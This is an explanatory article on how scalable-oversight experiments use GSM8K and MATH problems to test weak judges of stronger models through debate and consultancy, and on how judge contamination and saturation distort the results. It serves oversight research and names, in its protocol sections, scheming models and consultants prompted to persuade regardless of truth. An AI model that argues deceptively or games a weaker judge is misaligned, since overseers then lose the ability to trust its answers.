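# Validity problems in mathematics-based experiments on AI oversight

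## How oversight of stronger models is tested with mathematics problems

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. Researchers study it in small experiments in which a stronger AI model (the strong model) answers a question or argues for an answer, and a weaker model or a person (the judge) rules on it. The experimenters then count how often the judge rules correctly. Many of these experiments use mathematics problems because they have answer keys against which the judge's rulings can be checked. The results are evidence about oversight only under certain conditions, which experiments with mathematics problems can easily fail to meet.

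### Why the judge is weaker

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works when the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, training produces a model that merely sounds truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

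*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task by how hard they are for a person to rate. A person can demonstrate the first kind. A person can't perform the second kind, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine performs it well. Scalable oversight concerns the third kind, questions where a person can't judge even a finished and explained answer because its flaw is too subtle to spot unaided.

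The judge does not have to be human. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think developers may well use a previous-generation model to grade the next one during training, which makes the judge weaker by design than the model it grades. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also a weaker judge facing one strong model.

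Real cases of this kind can't be used for testing, because nobody can tell whether the judge was right about an answer that nobody can check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a method that avoids this problem, called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenters pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then supervise the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. The paper also allows a cheaper version, in which the answer key of an existing test replaces the experts.

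The mathematics experiments rely on an answer key. The judge must not see this key, and in a training experiment, the training must not use it either. Kenton and colleagues (2026) explain that if real tasks came with such a key, developers would train on it directly and would not need a judge.

### The protocols, on one problem

A protocol is the set of rules that fixes who argues, for which answer, and what the judge sees. An invented problem will serve for all of them. A teacher buys three packs of 12 pencils and gives away a quarter of the pencils; how many are left? There are 36 pencils, a quarter of 36 is 9, and 27 remain. Someone who takes a quarter of one pack, rather than of all three, subtracts 3 and gets 33. The judge must choose between 27 and 33. (The problem is of course far too easy to need oversight. It stands in for one the judge would struggle with.)

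In *direct question answering*, the judge sees the problem and the two options and picks one without any help from the strong model. Any other protocol should beat this baseline, since a judge who does no better after hearing arguments has gained nothing from them. The baseline also measures what the judge already knew, from training data or, for a person, from general knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measures the same thing by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

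In *consultancy*, one strong model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and in most versions the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate. Their version is an assigned protocol, meaning that the experimenter decides which answer the consultant defends, with a 50% chance of each. An earlier paper by the Google DeepMind group, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran every question twice instead. On the pencil problem the consultant would argue for 27 in one run. In the other it would have to make 33 look right, perhaps by saying that a pack holds 12, a quarter of 12 is 3, and 36 minus 3 is 33. The judge's accuracy is the average of the two:

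accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when it defends the wrong one)

In assigned consultancy, the single expert is openly dishonest half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, no better than chance. Michael and colleagues meant this setup to be harsh, describing it as a worst case of RLHF.

In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which side to argue. A competent model will work out 27 and argue for it, so the judge hears a case for 33 only when the model has made a mistake. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as a way to train models. The consultant picks a side and justifies it, and its reward is the judge's estimate of how likely that side is to be correct. After training, the consultant's pick is taken as the answer. Roger hopes that if true answers are easier to argue for than false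 ones, even a scheming model will learn to pick the true ones. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did no new runs for open consultancy. They used the assigned-consultancy runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the strong model gave when asked directly.

Researchers disagree about which version of consultancy to compare with debate. Roger thinks debate should have to beat open consultancy, because it is simpler and is what people would actually do with an untrusted expert. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that assigned consultancy can look artificially weak because it forces the consultant to defend answers it would never endorse. In a reply to Roger's post, a researcher who had used the 50/50 design defends it. If the consultant picks its own side and is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything,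 without supervising anything. Assigning the sides starts every protocol from 50%, so any information the judge gains shows up in the score. Both arguments seem right. The assigned version is better for measuring how much a judge learns from arguments, and the open version is closer to how people would use the model.

In *debate*, two strong models argue against each other before the judge. In assigned debate, one model, usually called Alice, must defend 27, and the other, Bob, must defend 33. The debates in the 2024 experiments ran for three rounds by default, with a limit of 150 words a turn, and the judge saw the models' arguments but not their private reasoning. Bob might open by arguing that the teacher gave away a quarter of a pack. Alice would reply that the teacher gave away a quarter of all 36 pencils. The judge then only has to decide which reading is right, and can do so by rereading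 the problem.

Debate is meant to narrow an argument too large for a judge to check in full to the one step that decides it. Irving and colleagues base their case for the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the judge can reach the right verdict without checking the whole argument. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their original game, each agent stated its own answer instead of being assigned a side, and both could give the same answer.

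*Open debate* restores part of that freedom. In the version of Kenton and colleagues (2024), one debater defends the answer it would give and the other gets the remaining option. If the first model says 27, its opponent must defend 33. Elasky and colleagues loosen the rules further by having a proposer write its own solution without being given options. A critic, a strong model that comments on another model's solution, may then agree or disagree. Neither model has to argue for an answer it rejects, so a comparison with open consultancy isolates what the critic adds. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead obtains sincere disagreement by having two strong models answer each question independently and keeping only the questions on which they differ.

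In most of these experiments, researchers prompt existing models to play the roles, without training any of them. In 2026 researchers also began to use debate on mathematics problems as a training method. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues (2026), Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique of it, and a weaker judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model plays both parts and learns from both rewards, while the judge stays fixed. Because the judge votes only on the final answer, on the pencil problem it would be ruling on the number 27, regardless of the working Alice gave.

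### From hidden stories to mathematics

The first successful debate experiments with language used reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues took questions from the QuALITY dataset about science-fiction stories averaging some 6,300 tokens (word fragments). The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only what they said and the short passages they quoted. This information gap was very effective at keeping the judges ignorant. In 91% of the debates, they put the chance of each answer between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument.

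Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the design with AI debaters and a judge who could not see the story. They recommended it because a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the transcript and answer alone.

The objection is that a hidden text is an odd model of superior ability. If the number of packs in the pencil problem were hidden in a story, no skill at arithmetic would get the judge to 27, but a single verified quotation, "three packs", would nearly settle the answer. The experiment would mostly test whether debaters can find and quote the right line. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in the reading studies come from this kind of retrieval. Kenton and colleagues (2024) expect future systems to exceed people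 in many abilities, including mathematical reasoning, and argue that the gap in an experiment should come from such abilities too. Michael and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study that they could not say how its result would carry over to differences in reasoning skill.

Mathematics problems create a reasoning gap, in which the judge and the strong model see the same problem and the model's only advantage is that it is better at solving it. Direct question answering, where the judge answers unaided, is also a fairer baseline in this setting because the judge has all the facts. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that under an information gap the unaided judge sees less than a judge who reads a debate, so beating the unaided judge proves little.

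Two collections of problems were already available. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Human writers composed them, and the team estimates that fewer than 2% contain serious errors. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. A typical problem asks how many sodas remain after a party where half the guests drink three each, two guests drink four each and one drinks five.

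MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Its 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, come from American high-school competitions and cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus at five levels of difficulty. The researchers gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

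Both collections are easy to mark. Each MATH solution ends with a short boxed answer that follows fixed rules, such as writing fractions in lowest terms, so a program can compare it with the reference. GSM8K answers are plain numbers. Comparing answers gives a final-answer label, a mark of right or wrong that depends only on the last line. This takes almost no effort per solution, while a marker who reads the reasoning needs time and expertise.

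Wrong options are also easy to produce. To turn GSM8K into a two-option test, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had a model write 32 short computer programs as attempted solutions to each problem and ran them. They used a program whose output matched the reference answer as the right option and one with a different output as the wrong option. For the pencil problem, the judge would compare a program that prints 27 with one that prints 33 because of a mistake a model had actually made. On this and the other tasks without a hidden text, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over direct question answering. MATH came into use in the training experiments. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on it, while Kenton and colleagues (2026) chose a private set of harder problems resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

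### Five premises

A score from such an experiment says something about oversight only if five things are true of it.

1. The judge does not already know the answer. This fails under contamination, when the judge's training data contained the pencil problem, or a close copy of it, along with the number 27.

2. The judge's verdict depends on the arguments. This fails through re-solving, when the judge works out 36 − 9 for itself and sides with whoever said 27, so that the debate could have been blank.

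3. The strong model errs often enough. This fails at saturation, when an open protocol produces so few wrong answers that deference, accepting whatever the strong model says without checking, scores as well as careful judging.

4. The strong model has a real advantage on these problems. This fails when the judge solves them about as well as the strong model does, since an argument then has nothing to teach it, however large the difference between the two models on other tasks.

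5. The final-answer label stands for what an overseer would have to judge. This fails when the reasoning matters and the label ignores it: a solution in which the teacher gives away a whole pack and then finds three pencils in a drawer also ends in 27.

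## What the grade-school mathematics experiments found

In 2024 and 2025, researchers ran three sets of oversight experiments on GSM8K problems. Debate did better than assigned consultancy in all three. It gained little or nothing over direct question answering in the first two sets and a few points in the last.

### Nine tasks and four judges

The largest study, by Kenton and colleagues (2024), used nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. Three tasks hid a text from the judge and one used images. The other five, which hid nothing, were GSM8K, general exam questions, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing. For each turn of a debate, it wrote four arguments and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini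 Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google.

On GSM8K, the judge chose between a correct program and an incorrect one, both drawn from 32 attempts by Gemini Pro 1.0. An example in the conference version of the paper by Kenton and colleagues asks how many hours Joy will need to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The answer is 5. One option is a function whose name refers to a number of hours, and the other's name refers to a number of pages, so a judge could choose correctly from the names without checking any arithmetic.

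This way of building the test also excludes problems that Gemini Pro 1.0 always or never solves, because a problem is usable only if the 32 attempts include at least one right program and one wrong one. When Gemini Pro 1.0 serves as judge, it has to spot its own mistakes.

For the main comparison, the researchers pooled the five tasks without a hidden text. To test each difference between protocols, they randomly swapped the protocol labels 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these swaps that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, and they treated values below 0.05 as significant.

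| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse | probably too weak to learn much from a debate |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) | informative about oversight |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | informative about oversight |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | worse | same model as the debaters, so no gap to bridge |

They concluded that debate has a small benefit or none on such tasks. Even the small benefit is uncertain, because testing four judges gives four chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

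The appendix shows the results for GSM8K alone in a bar chart with error bars but no printed values. With only 128 questions, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points if a judge is right 80% of the time. Pooling five tasks (640 questions) reduces it to about ±3. Comparing the protocols on the same questions helps somewhat, but the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of three or four points on grade-school mathematics.

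Changes to the set-up made little difference. Judges did no better when they first saw six worked examples, and using a single sampled argument instead of the best of four did not noticeably lower their accuracy. Reducing the number of rounds had no significant effect. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict tended to make results worse, if it had any effect.

The researchers also checked whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. This matters because training models to win debates will make them more persuasive, whether or not it makes them more truthful. They ran one-turn debates between five debaters of different strength and rated them using Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. On their scale, a debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent should win about 61% of the time. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated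 debaters on the hidden-text tasks, but their accuracy hardly changed on the others. However, debaters found the right answer easier to defend than the wrong one, particularly on tasks without hidden text, which is a good sign for the theory behind debate.

### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy is much more consistent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites three separate sets of experiments that found it. But Kenton and colleagues warn that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. According to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the result amounts to saying that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

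This effect can be large. Suppose a judge working alone picks the right option on 80% of problems, and a consultant can change the judge's mind in half of the cases where they disagree, whichever side it argues. When the consultant defends the right answer, it corrects the judge on half of the 20% that the judge would have got wrong, and accuracy rises to 90%. When it defends the wrong answer, it misleads the judge on half of the 80% that the judge would have got right, and accuracy falls to 40%. The average of the two is 65%. Now suppose two debaters argue opposite sides and their arguments cancel out. The judge's accuracy stays at 80%, which is 15 points higher than with consultancy, even though the debate didn't help the judge.

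If *a* is the judge's accuracy alone and *s* is the share of contrary verdicts that the consultant can overturn, then

accuracy in assigned consultancy = a − s × (a − ½)

The more the judge already knows, the more assigned consultancy costs. A judge who starts at 50% loses nothing. In the reading experiments judges start not far from 50%, so the comparison with debate is reasonably fair there. On mathematics problems the judge may start much higher, so debate can win by a wide margin merely by doing no harm. (The formula assumes that the consultant is equally persuasive on both sides. If true answers are easier to argue for, the loss is smaller.)

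The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues fit this pattern. They answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and were right 51% of the time before an assigned consultancy and 49% of the time afterwards. The formula predicts almost no change for people who start that close to 50%.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* includes a fairer baseline, called double consultancy, in which the judge reads two strong models' independent answers and reasoning but the models never respond to each other. If debate beats this baseline, the exchange between the models must have helped.

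### A replication, and a study with calculators

A small replication later in 2024 used only GSM8K. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers, each with a supporting solution, and paired them with the correct answers. Seven models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in single-turn debates. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

The results were much the same as before. Debate slightly outperformed assigned consultancy but did not consistently outperform the judge alone. Debaters rated more persuasive by the same Elo method did not make the judges more accurate. Some pairings did not test oversight, because GPT-4o was judging debaters far weaker than itself.

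The replication also found some evidence that judges favour models like themselves. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last among the debaters, but neither Llama judge did. If a debater's rating depends partly on its resemblance to the judge, there is less reason to expect higher-rated debaters to lead to more accurate verdicts.

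The benchmark that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues published in 2025 grew out of exploratory work on GSM8K, which produced results more favorable to debate. The exploratory work used 100 problems and one judge, GPT-4o mini, which never had a calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each argued both with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 argued without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the wrong answers, under instructions to prefer misunderstandings to arithmetic slips. One suggested error was reading "4 more than last time" as "last time was 4 more". It also had to remove any quirk of style that would let a judge spot the wrong solution without following the mathematics.

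The study measures how much more a strong model earns by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, on a scale from −2 to 2. It reports this score instead of the judge's accuracy. The judge alone scored 1.24. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A single one-sided argument, with no questions from the judge, scored 1.23.

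These scores are easier to interpret as probabilities. For the judge alone, and for debates in which two copies of one model speak at the same time, the score equals 4p − 2, where p is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. By this formula, the judge alone gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%, and the two versions of simultaneous debate raised it to 85% and 86%. The favourable result is therefore a gain of four or five percentage points, which the 2024 study could have missed on its 128 GSM8K questions. The researchers describe their experiment as small and ask for more questions and more judges.

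Part of the gain from debate may come from reading worked arithmetic, which the judge might have produced itself if it had been allowed to write out its work. It was instructed to reply with only the symbol of one option, so when it answered alone, it had to solve a multi-step problem without writing any steps down. In a debate, it could read the steps in the debaters' arguments.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultancy scores were very low because talking with the consultant left the judge open to manipulation. Their evidence is that one-sided arguments without questions did much better. But the prompts also differed. The consultant was told that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct, and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The models that gave one-sided arguments had the debaters' prompt, which asked for a plausible interpretation of the question that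 would make their answer right. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the instructions.

Unlike the replication, this study found that debaters who scored higher with the judge also had a larger advantage when arguing for the truth. Part of that trend is built into the measures, since both are calculated from the same probabilities. When the judge's probability for the right answer rises from 80% to 90%, the advantage of arguing for the truth goes up. The debater's expected score also goes up, because its calculation assumes that debaters tend to pick the higher-scoring side. The replication found no such trend, and its result is more informative because its Elo ratings came from wins against other debaters, not from those probabilities.

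### Three explanations for the weak results

One explanation is that debate doesn't help with reasoning. When the judge can see all the information, it errs because it can't follow some step, and hearing two models disagree about that step may not help. If this is right, debate should bring no gain on any such task, however hard the problems or skilled the judge.

Later experiments count against this as a general claim. Elasky and colleagues tested programming problems and abstract grid puzzles with nothing hidden from the judge. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts over open consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no effect. In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate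 and reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% for training with the same judge and no critic. The gain is small, but even training on the answer key reached only 77.3%.

A second possibility, which Kenton and colleagues (2024) favour, is that the judges didn't know how to use a debate. Developers tune models to answer questions and choose tuning methods partly by scores on question-answering tests, so a model has had far more practice at answering than at judging an argument between two others. If this explanation is right, the debates already contain what the judge needs, and a person or a trained judge reading them should do better, even on easy problems.

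Their error analysis gives this some support. They read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had ruled wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, and the judge had failed to act on it. None of these debates was about GSM8K, but a judge that ignores a correct objection in a logic puzzle could well do the same in a word problem. The six worked examples that made no difference are evidence the other way, but weak evidence, because a few examples in a prompt are much less than training.

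The comparison between human and AI judges by Carro and colleagues is harder to interpret than it seems, because the people started with much lower accuracy. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people had far more errors to correct than these two models, so the difference in results may have as much to do with the starting point as with skill at judging.

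That is the third explanation: the problems themselves could not show a benefit. Suppose a debate corrects 30% of the verdicts that a judge would have got wrong and spoils 5% of those it would have got right. The change in accuracy is then

0.30 × (1 − a) − 0.05 × a

where *a* is again the judge's accuracy alone. A judge who starts at 50% gains 12.5 points. One who starts at 80% gains 2, and one who starts at 95% loses about 3. The debates are equally good in all three cases. On this account, the same untrained judges should benefit from debate once the problems are hard enough, while on grade-school problems even a trained judge would have little left to gain.

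The 2024 results partly fit this account. Gemini Pro 1.5, the most accurate of the four judges, did worse with debate than without it, as expected of the judge with the fewest errors to correct. But Gemma 7B, the least accurate, also did worse with debate, even though it had the most errors to correct. The difficulty of the problems can't explain Gemma's result, but Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Both explanations are probably partly right.

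Separating the effects of problem difficulty and judge training would require testing the same protocol and judges on easy and hard problems, with and without training the judges to evaluate debates. The later successful experiments don't provide this comparison. Elasky and colleagues changed the tasks, models and form of debate together, and say they do not attempt to fully reconcile the conflicting results. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used harder mathematics problems, about two-thirds of which the judge model solves by itself, but they also trained the debaters, so their gain can't be attributed to the harder problems alone.

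## Judges that have already seen GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, including their answers. Developers have since trained language models on large parts of the internet, so a judge may have memorized the answer to a problem it could not otherwise solve. Its accuracy without help then reflects memorization as well as skill, and there are fewer errors for a debate to correct.

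### Forms of contamination

Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or close copies of them in training data, takes several forms. *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares a contaminated model to a student who, before an exam, has seen paraphrases of the questions, a hint about which chapter the exam covers, the actual questions, or the questions with their answers.

Researchers gave small models extra training on different kinds of material. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest in a family of open models from Alibaba, scored 15.6% on GSM8K before this training. Its score stayed below 16% after training on texts about related subjects or about the benchmark. It rose to 30.3% after training on the benchmark's questions alone, and to 31.2% after training on the questions with their answers.

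Reworded problems can inflate scores even more if a model trains on enough of them. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained two Llama 2 models on paraphrases of GSM8K test problems. In one paraphrase, ducks that "lay" 16 eggs a day became ducks that "produce" them. The larger model's score on the original test rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, and the smaller one's from 14.6% to 86.7%. Because the models were deliberately trained on paraphrases of the whole test set, these results are evidence of how much paraphrases can inflate a score, but not of how often they do.

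Some exposure is legitimate, because the creators of both benchmarks published the training split for others to train on. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that the company mixed parts of both training splits into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI checked that the GSM8K test split was absent, and advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K as partly a measure of general ability and partly a result of tuning for that benchmark.

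Even a model trained only on the training set can see test problems. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) found that 228 of the 5,000 MATH test questions, nearly 5%, share long runs of identical text with the training set.

Memorized answers are a particular worry in debate training, because an experimenter who trains debaters on MATH would normally use its training split, which developers openly train other models on. A judge that remembers the answers to those problems passes them on through its votes, so the debaters learn partly from the answer key, which the experiment was meant not to use. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by training on a private set of problems.

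### What a judge's memory does to a measured gain

When a model that solves problems is contaminated, its score is too high. When a judge is contaminated, the comparison between protocols goes wrong as well. (Memory in the strong model does less harm. A debater that knows the answer by heart still knows more than the judge, though it may be worse at explaining why the answer is right.)

Suppose a judge remembers the answers to 40% of the problems and always rules correctly on those. On the other 60%, it is right 70% of the time when it works alone. Its overall accuracy is

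0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 70% = 82%

Now suppose that debate really helps, and raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% on the problems it does not remember. If the judge keeps all its remembered answers, its accuracy after debate is

0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 80% = 88%

The experimenter sees a gain of 6 points instead of 10. Detecting the smaller gain takes nearly three times as many questions, so a study of ordinary size may well report no effect.

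Debate can also talk the judge out of answers that it remembered. In an assigned debate, one side always argues for the wrong option. A judge that remembers 27 as the answer to the pencil problem, without knowing why, may have no reply to a plausible case for 33. If it gives up a fifth of its remembered answers, its accuracy is

0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 80% = 80%

Debate now scores 2 points below the judge alone and looks harmful, although it adds 10 points on the problems that resemble real oversight.

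If *c* is the share of problems whose answers the judge remembers, *g* is the true gain on the others, and *d* is the share of remembered answers that the judge gives up, then

measured gain = (1 − c) × g − c × d

With the numbers above, debate appears useless once the judge gives up 15% of what it remembers.

Those lost answers shouldn't count against debate, because in real oversight the judge has no remembered answers to lose. A good judge shouldn't abandon a right answer, but *g* already subtracts the correct verdicts that debate spoils on problems the judge doesn't remember.

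The size of *d* for an actual judge is an open question. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped after debates, which suggests that arguments can lead a judge to abandon right answers. Those answers did not necessarily come from memory, and memorised answers may be harder or easier to change.

### Old problems against fresh ones

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write a second benchmark that matches the first and see whether models do worse on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. Human writers produced 2,108 new problems without using language models. The team removed problems for which a second person reached a different answer, then those that failed a quality audit, then enough others to make the answers about as large as those in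 GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

The new problems seem well matched to the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.1 problems in 15 minutes when the problems were old, and 4.4 when they were new.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, as did the Gemma family to a lesser extent. Gemini, GPT and Claude models had little or no drop. The four judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues came from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, so only one belonged to a family with signs of contamination.

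The size of the drop also gives a rough estimate of *c*. If a model solves a share *p* of fresh problems, and always gets remembered ones right, then

drop on fresh problems = c × (1 − p)

The hypothetical judge above would score 12 points lower on fresh problems than on old ones (0.40 × 30%), a larger drop than any model in the study showed. A judge that solves 70% of fresh problems and drops by 8 points would remember about 27% of the old ones. A true 10-point gain from debate would then show as 7.3 points, if the judge kept all its remembered answers. Memory therefore probably explains only a small part of the weak results on GSM8K.

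This estimate has two weaknesses. First, a small drop is poor evidence of how much a strong model has memorized. A model that solves 95% of fresh problems could have memorized the entire old test and still drop by only 5 points. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models have seen GSM8K problems too, but reason well enough for it not to matter. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Second, if a judge could solve the remembered problems anyway, the experiment's problem is saturation. Debate would have had no errors to correct on those problems even without the judge's memory, so the memory does no extra harm.

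The other weakness is that the models in this test wrote out their working, while the judge in the 2025 study by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had to reply with a single symbol. Memory could help a judge much more when it can't write out its working, and this test would not detect that.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search the training data for the benchmark, usually by comparing runs of consecutive words, called n-grams. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI counted an overlap of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

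The number of matches found by an overlap check depends heavily on how long a run of shared words it requires. *TinyGSM* (2023) checked 11 million GPT-written word problems against the GSM8K test split. Only 22 shared a run of 13 words with a test problem, but about 38,000 shared a run of 8. Short runs match many problems by harmless coincidence, while long runs miss test problems that a person or a model has reworded.

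Paraphrased test problems can be searched for by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, but this works badly for word problems. In the tests for *TinyGSM*, the embeddings mostly reflected the topic of a problem, so two unrelated calculations about eggs could look more alike than the same calculation about eggs and about pencils. Yang and colleagues use embeddings only to pick out the most similar training examples, and then have a strong language model check whether any of them restates the test problem. This catches more paraphrases, but like the other methods it requires access to the training data, which an oversight researcher who uses another company's model as a judge doesn't have.

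### Testing what a model remembers

Researchers who can't see a model's training data have to infer contamination from how the model behaves. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample from MATH, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model reproduced any problems from two sets published in 2025, after the models were released. This contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH problems.

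The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off problems, compared with 72.2% when it saw them in full. This doesn't prove that it remembered the answers, because a model that remembered only the questions could fill in the missing text and then solve the problem. In an example from the paper, a sister model recites the missing text before working through the problem.

The test can also miss contamination. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but Qwen3-14B, the version tuned for conversation, completed 7.4%. Tuning had presumably made the model less likely to recite the problems, without erasing them from its memory. Oversight experiments normally use conversational models as judges, so a low completion rate would be weak evidence that a judge hasn't seen the problems. A model can also guess the ending of a problem it hasn't seen if the experimenter shows too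 much of it. With 80% of each problem visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of 30 competition problems that it can't have seen.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, developed a method called CoDeC that doesn't depend on recitation. It works as follows:

1. Measure how probable the model finds the text of a problem.
2. Put another problem from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
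3. Repeat this for the whole benchmark and count the problems whose text became less probable.

The extra problem usually raises the probability if the benchmark is unfamiliar, because it gives the model a useful example of the style. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra problem adds nothing new and disturbs the memorised sequence, so the probability falls. On models with public training data, the method almost perfectly separated whole datasets the models had seen from those they had not.

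A CoDeC score is the percentage of problems whose text became less probable, not the percentage that the model remembers. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a red flag. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60% because they resemble the training data or their items have little in common. The method also can't show whether a model has seen a particular problem, and it needs token probabilities, which companies often don't release for closed models.

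Large models can pass the contamination test even when they have trained on the data. The developer of Qwen2.5 deliberately included the GSM8K training split in its training data and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. As expected, the 1.5-billion-parameter version has a contamination score of 100% on the training split and 27% on the test split. But the 72-billion-parameter version scores only 45% on the training split. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorised text because they can work the problems out.

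*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) applied CoDeC to four small open models. Its reference was Pythia, a model whose training data predates both benchmarks.

| Model | CoDeC score on MATH | CoDeC score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9% | 1.3% |

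Senatorov and colleagues conclude that much of the MATH test set "is solvable by recall", but the scores don't support so strong a claim. No score passes the 80% threshold, and the researchers made their own split of about 10,000 MATH problems. The official test split has only 5,000, so theirs must include problems from the official training split, which developers may use freely. The scores do suggest that these models, especially Falcon3-3B, have learned the style or the text of MATH better than a clean model would have.

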